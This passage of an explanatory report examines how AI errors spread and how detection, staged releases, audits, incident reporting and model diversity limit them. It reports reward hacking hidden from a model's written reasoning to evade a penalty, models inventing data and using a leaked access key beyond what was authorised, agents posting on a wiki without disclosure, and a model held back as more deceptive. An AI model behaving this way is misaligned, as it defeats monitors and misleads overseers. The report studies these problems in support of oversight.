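*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized such shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. The model could then take a shortcut and avoid the penalty by leaving it out of its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share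 of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from 89 to 80. An observer would have seen a modest improvement by reading only the reasoning, or a large one by only counting suspicious words, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

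In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but it does not establish that the penalty caused the increase in hacking. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

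The accident lowers p, the chance that a decision leads to a report. A monitor that caught every openly discussed hack would have caught 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end. If the company then used the model's solutions to train its successor, the examples with undiscussed hacks would be the most likely to pass inspection.

### What developers can remove

The fastest repair is an instruction like the one that suppressed mentions of goblins in Codex. It takes effect without any training, but the error may return when someone uses the model without the instruction or trains a new model on answers from before the fix.

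Filtering can keep known examples of an error out of the next model's training data. It works best when the error involves a distinctive word, but someone still has to check what the filter removes. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs in its data were legitimate, while many mentions of pigeons were not. For hidden traits, removing the obvious word may not help much. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) removed the name of a preferred thing from the training targets, and the student model still acquired the preference.

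Filters can also fail on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour passed to student models even though the records they learned from had been filtered. In the larger models, this happened even when the filter kept most of the data. The experiments did not identify what carried the behaviour. The paper suggests that the pattern may lie in which tasks survive the filter. If so, a reviewer could approve every record and still miss it.

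Retraining on cleaned data can remove an error from the model more thoroughly, if the cleaning found the relevant examples. Developers can save work by starting from an earlier version without the error. For the goblins, that might mean repeating part of the fine-tuning. For an error learned from Common Crawl, it could mean repeating the first and most expensive stage, because every later version builds on it.

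Unlearning methods try to avoid that cost by adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. Someone still has to identify the material first, so unlearning shortens the repair but not the search for the cause. It is also hard to confirm that the error is gone. A model might stop completing the 1950s passage with "vegetative electron microscopy" but still use the phrase when drafting a methods section. Neither case shows how well unlearning would have worked, because OpenAI did not report trying it on the goblins and Snoswell and colleagues did not test it.

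A newer method looks for inherited traits that nobody has named. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares the changes that several datasets from the same teacher make to a student's internal numbers. Most of the changes vary between datasets because different tasks require different abilities, but a hidden trait changes the numbers in nearly the same direction each time, so what the changes have in common can reveal the trait. Outside researchers can use this method only if the developer publishes the model's weights or gives them access.

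## Can detection be made faster, or spread slower?

Detection can be much faster if someone checks an AI system's answers against known ones. When mistakes show only after months, slowing the spread usually prevents more harm than speeding up detection. People can change four quantities in the growth formula: the chance that a decision leads to a report (p), the outcome delay (D), the correction time (L) and the growth rate (r). When an update reaches everyone at once, the number of affected decisions a day (n) replaces the growth rate.

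### Audits with known answers

An auditor can regularly ask an AI system questions that experts have already answered. For those questions the outcome delay almost disappears, because nobody has to wait for a blood test or a loan default. In the invented case of the tablet and the antacid, the company could have tested the system against a list of official drug intervals after every update. If the list had included that pair, the company would have found the error on 1 March instead of 30 May.

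Random questions find common errors quickly. If an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions a day drawn from users' requests, an error that affects one answer in 100 will appear about ten times on the first day. An error that affects one answer in a million will take almost three years to appear, on average, so rare but dangerous subjects need their own lists of questions. The auditor also has to keep the questions out of training data, or the model may learn those answers and still get similar questions wrong.

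Auditors can also test the people or programs that are supposed to catch mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that one AI model writes and another reviews. If b is the chance that the first model makes a certain kind of flaw in a given task, and t is the chance that the second misses it, the share of tasks in which a flaw escapes is

(average b × average t) + covariance of b and t.

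The covariance is positive when both models do badly on the same tasks. To measure it, Ghanem proposes planting known flaws in code and comparing how often the reviewer misses them with how often it misses the first model's own flaws. If the reviewer misses 20% of the planted flaws but 60% of the first model's, three times as many flaws escape as would if the two models' mistakes were independent. A company that tested its reviewer only with planted flaws would then overestimate p.

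### A comparison group kept off the model

Some errors look like ordinary bad luck in any single case. An organisation can expose them by handling some cases without the model, ideally chosen at random, and comparing the results. This makes a higher failure rate easier to recognise, though it doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. A bad winter, for example, affects both groups, so it can't hide the model's effect. The comparison also works for errors present from the first day.

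The groups may need to be large. A standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs about 280 patients in each group to tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 1%. It needs about 43,000 in each to tell 1.2% from 1%. Fifty clinics that each see 100 patients a day would reach that number in 17 days if they kept half their patients off the model. If they kept only 5% off, they would need about 83 days, because the comparison group would grow more slowly. Both times exclude the delay before patients' outcomes are known.

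Patients kept off the model for comparison lose the benefit if it works well. The comparison fails if their doctors consult another chatbot that makes the same mistake, or if the organisation measures the wrong result, as OpenAI did when it measured users' approval of the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Pooled incident reports

Scattered complaints can delay an investigation even when many people have noticed a problem. Rules that send reports to one place reduce the number of affected decisions needed to detect it. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.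 The national authority then has seven days to act, and must immediately notify the Commission.

The duty probably has little effect yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. In July 2026, several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise these systems, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports.

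Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can already sign a separate code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), those that sign must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other developers a clear way to report incidents.

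Reports about one model may still go to different regulators. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, now receives incident reports when the same company or group made both the product and the model inside it. If a pharmacy chain's app runs on another company's model and counts as high-risk, an incident report would go to a national authority instead. Someone would then have to notice that this report and one sent to the AI Office describe the same error.

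All these deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't help anyone recognise the error. An error that doubles every 7 days grows to about 4.4 times its original size in 15 days, unless the company stops it before reporting. A silent error, like the one in the invented case, may never qualify as a serious incident.

An incident can also fall outside the categories. In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that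 the posts did not clearly fit either.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, its term for AI that fails to follow human values and safety goals. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first six reports, which all concern unreleased models or training runs. During training, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model used a leaked access key to look for some earnings figures, still could not find them, and made them up.

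Such reports could help other developers recognise the same behaviour sooner. But OpenAI decides what to disclose, and a wrong drug interval from an otherwise well-behaved model would probably not count as misalignment.

Companies can also look for complaints that users never formally report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find and diagnose failures from users' responses in conversations. This raises p when users object to an answer, but much less when they believe the mistake.

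### Faster searches and slower checks

Automated reference checks, like those in the citation audits, remove the outcome delay for invented references and make detection much more likely. Some academic search tools run a check before the user sees an answer. They label every paper they retrieve, and ordinary software rejects any draft that cites a label that doesn't match a retrieved paper. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a separate checker, which flagged seven. All seven were real works with missing identifiers, altered titles or similar defects.

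Authors now have more reason to run such a check. Tay reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check an AI's output, such as invented references. After the ban, arXiv will accept their new papers only after a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

AI has also become good at finding software flaws. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help. Ghanem reports that they also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

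The Linux kernel shows what happens when such tools come into wide use. TechSpot (2026) reports the number of CVEs, or entries in the main public catalogue of security flaws, that developers fixed in each version:

| Linux version | CVEs fixed per release |
|---|---|
| 6.9 to 6.19 | About 500 |
| From 7.0 | About 1,000 |
| 7.2 | Over 1,500 |
| 7.3 (expected) | Possibly over 2,000 |

AI tools found most of the recent flaws, and the total is now close to 2,000 per release. The large majority are minor or affect obsolete drivers and features. Maintainers deleted old code that was not worth repairing, including the whole subsystem for ISDN, an early digital telephone technology.

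The surge could make kernel bugs look longer-lived in records like those Qu used. A tool that finds a flaw from 2010 adds a 16-year lifetime to the average, even though the flaw might have gone undetected for much longer without the tool.

The bottleneck is now the people who have to check the reports. Two years ago, the Linux kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week. In 2026 it received five to ten a day, at least 11 times as many. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

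A backlog of unchecked reports can cancel much of the gain from faster detection. If 50 reports arrive each week and maintainers can check 30, the backlog reaches 1,040 after a year. A new report then waits almost 35 weeks unless someone moves it forward. Correction therefore takes longer even though detection is faster, and attackers with similar tools may find the same flaw during the wait. Maintainers can reduce the danger by checking the most serious reports first, though they have to skim each report to judge how serious it is.

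### A staged release, worked through

In a staged release, a company gives an update to a small share of users and waits before extending it. This lowers n, the number of affected decisions a day, so fewer people receive wrong answers while the company waits for a report.

If an assistant answers 10 million medication questions a day and an update makes it get one in 100 wrong, it will give 100,000 wrong answers a day at full release. This matches the daily rate in the earlier example of a faulty update, where users could see the mistake at once and the correction took 30 days, so about 3 million decisions were affected in total.

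Now suppose the company first gives the update to 1% of users for 14 days. The error affects 1,000 decisions a day, so with the usual p of 1 in 10,000, the first report takes ten days on average. If the company then stops the expansion but leaves the update in place for that 1% until the repair is ready, the error affects about 40,000 decisions in total. If it withdraws the update as soon as the report arrives, the error affects about 10,000.

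The first stage works much less well for other errors:

| Error | Affected decisions during the 14 days | Chance of a report by day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in 100, visible at once | 14,000 | 75% |
| One answer in a million, visible at once | 1.4 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| One answer in 100, visible after 180 days | 14,000 | None |

Two weeks without a report are therefore weak evidence that the update is sound. The 1% of users ask 1.4 million questions in that time. Even if 2% of the answers were wrong, there would be about a 6% chance that nobody reported one.

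A longer first stage would not help much with the rare error. Even at full release, that error affects only ten decisions a day, so the first report would take almost three years. To catch the slow error in the first stage, the company would have to keep the update at 1% for more than six months. The error would then affect about 220,000 decisions, compared with 21 million at full release.

A small release stage can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company released only to some of its staff. They saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and used those failures to build new tests.

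### Rollback, slower adoption and withholding

A rollback shortens the correction time if the company has an earlier version without the error. In the full-release example, restoring the old version within two days instead of 30 cuts the number of affected decisions from 3 million to 210,000. With an outcome delay of 180 days, the same rollback only cuts it from 21 million to about 18 million, because most of the affected decisions are made before anyone knows there is a problem.

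Slower adoption helps most with these delayed outcomes. If hospitals expand a model's use so that the number of affected decisions doubles every 105 days, that number doubles only twice in the 210 days it takes for outcomes to appear and the error to be corrected, and the total is about 40,000 affected decisions. But at that pace, going from one hospital to about 1,000 takes almost three years. A hospital that waits also learns nothing unless the early users measure and publish their results.

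Slow adoption makes less sense where outcomes are known quickly. Hospitals could have tested Epic's first sepsis model within weeks, so waiting three years without testing it would have gained them little.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Withholding a model prevents its faults from affecting any decisions, but this only works for faults that the tests can find. OpenAI's tests had missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

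### What holding back costs

People who can't use a good system are also worse off. Suppose the medical assistant would prevent 20 serious medication mistakes a day at full release. If it has a hidden error that affects 100,000 people a day and seriously harms one in 1,000 of them, it would seriously harm 100 people a day.

If the harm takes 180 days to show and 30 more to correct, full release of a faulty assistant harms 21,000 people. Limiting the assistant to 1% of users for 180 days avoids nearly all of that harm, but allows about 3,600 other mistakes that a full release would have prevented. If we count each harm and each prevented mistake equally, the limit is worthwhile when the chance that the assistant has such a fault is above roughly 17%.

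The answer changes if the mistake is visible at once and the company can roll back in two days. Full release of the faulty version then harms about 200 people, while a 14-day stage at 1% allows about 280 mistakes that the update would have prevented. That stage would do more harm than it avoided even if the update were certain to contain the error. A larger, shorter stage would do better. Releasing the update to 10% of users for one day allows only 18 mistakes that it would have prevented and has a 63% chance of producing a report.

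Delaying updates can also delay repairs, as it did for the Java projects without an automatic update tool. A rule that made every organisation wait six months before installing each update would protect them from new errors but leave them with the old ones for longer.

### Do different models catch each other's mistakes?

A simple way to check a model's answer is to ask the same question several times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that this check misses. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if the model gave an answer with the same meaning in all 15 further attempts. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew larger, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

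A detector that measures how much a model's answers vary did well on errors that changed from one answer to the next, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, its AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. It treated the repeated wrong answers as reliable.

A second model was more useful. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also added the second model's internal signals to a trained detector, which improved its detection of self-consistent errors in every test. In one comparison, the second model's size mattered more than whether it came from a different model family.

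Adding more copies of one model achieves very little. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers was correct. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4. With this correlation, even a million copies would be worth no more than 1.43. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy on its own, a difference within the margin of error.

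Across four model families, the correlation between different models averaged 0.40. Ten forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that number above about 2.5. Much of the similarity between copies came from training on preference data. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so developers have a good reason to keep it. The study used questions about common misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they are on other subjects.

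*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) casts doubt on buying models from different companies as a remedy. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what remained. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, but sharing a maker made no significant difference. They conclude that adding providers does not address the main source of the correlation.

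They also show why adding models stops helping. If each model's remaining behaviour has variance σ², the variance of the average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first part but not the second, which made up about half of a single model's variance in this experiment.

The finding about providers is tentative. The seven models included two each from three companies and one from a fourth, so only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and found that a shared company did matter on one of their two leaderboards. The two market studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Replacing copies with different models can lower the correlation considerably, even if it matters little which companies those models come from.

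Different models can also make the same error because they read the same material, as happened with bixonimania. In another simulation, Ross and colleagues showed every AI trader the same false claims that an asset was overvalued. Prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders.

Checks that don't rely on a language model are more independent. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of fault they cover, conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs avoid the models' blind spots. People are only partly independent of one another. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately by different people, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

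### The defence of a single model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the use of one algorithm across a field, focusing mainly on hiring. Critics fear that it would shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however firms rank the candidates. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Many more applicants missed out in Kim and colleagues' simulation, but Kim and colleagues counted interviews, and several firms can interview the same person.

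This reply works only where something limits the number of people affected. Nothing limits how many patients can receive the same wrong drug interval, and Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate with one algorithm, because its ranking directly determines who gets hired. With many algorithms, the result depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. The update formula partly supports this. Suppose ten models with equal numbers of users replace the single one, and each has a different error that is just as common among its own users. Together, the ten errors affect about 3.1 million decisions, compared with 3 million for one shared error, and each needs its own first report and repair. Clean-up is also simpler with one error, because investigators can search for the same mistake everywhere.

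The advantage reverses for slow errors if someone compares the models' answers. When a single model makes an error whose outcome takes 180 days to appear, the error affects 21 million decisions. If ten models make different mistakes, their disagreement is visible on the first day, and the total could stay near 3.1 million. Someone still has to work out which answer is right, and comparing answers won't reveal a mistake that all ten models make.

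Hedden and Raghavan identify another way a single algorithm's mistakes can go undetected. An algorithm that always chooses what looks best may drop a good option after a few unlucky results, and then never collect the evidence that would reveal the mistake. They prove that, given enough time, separate algorithms are more likely than one shared algorithm to produce the evidence needed to identify the better of two options. They add that large platforms already reduce this problem by deliberately trying less promising options.

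One proposed remedy is to combine many algorithms into one. In simulated hiring, a shared system that pooled all the firms' information chose better candidates than separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. However, the simulated firms made independent errors, while real models often make the same ones. A combined system that reports only an average would also hide the disagreements that could reveal an error, so its operator would need to record them.

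One advantage of a single model is that its maker can repair it for everyone at once. But a hospital with a second model ready can switch to it while engineers look for the cause of a fault. Without one, the hospital must keep using the faulty model or do the work by hand. A single system also lets one organisation refuse a correction on everyone's behalf, as the Australian government did for almost three years after Robodebt came under heavy public criticism.
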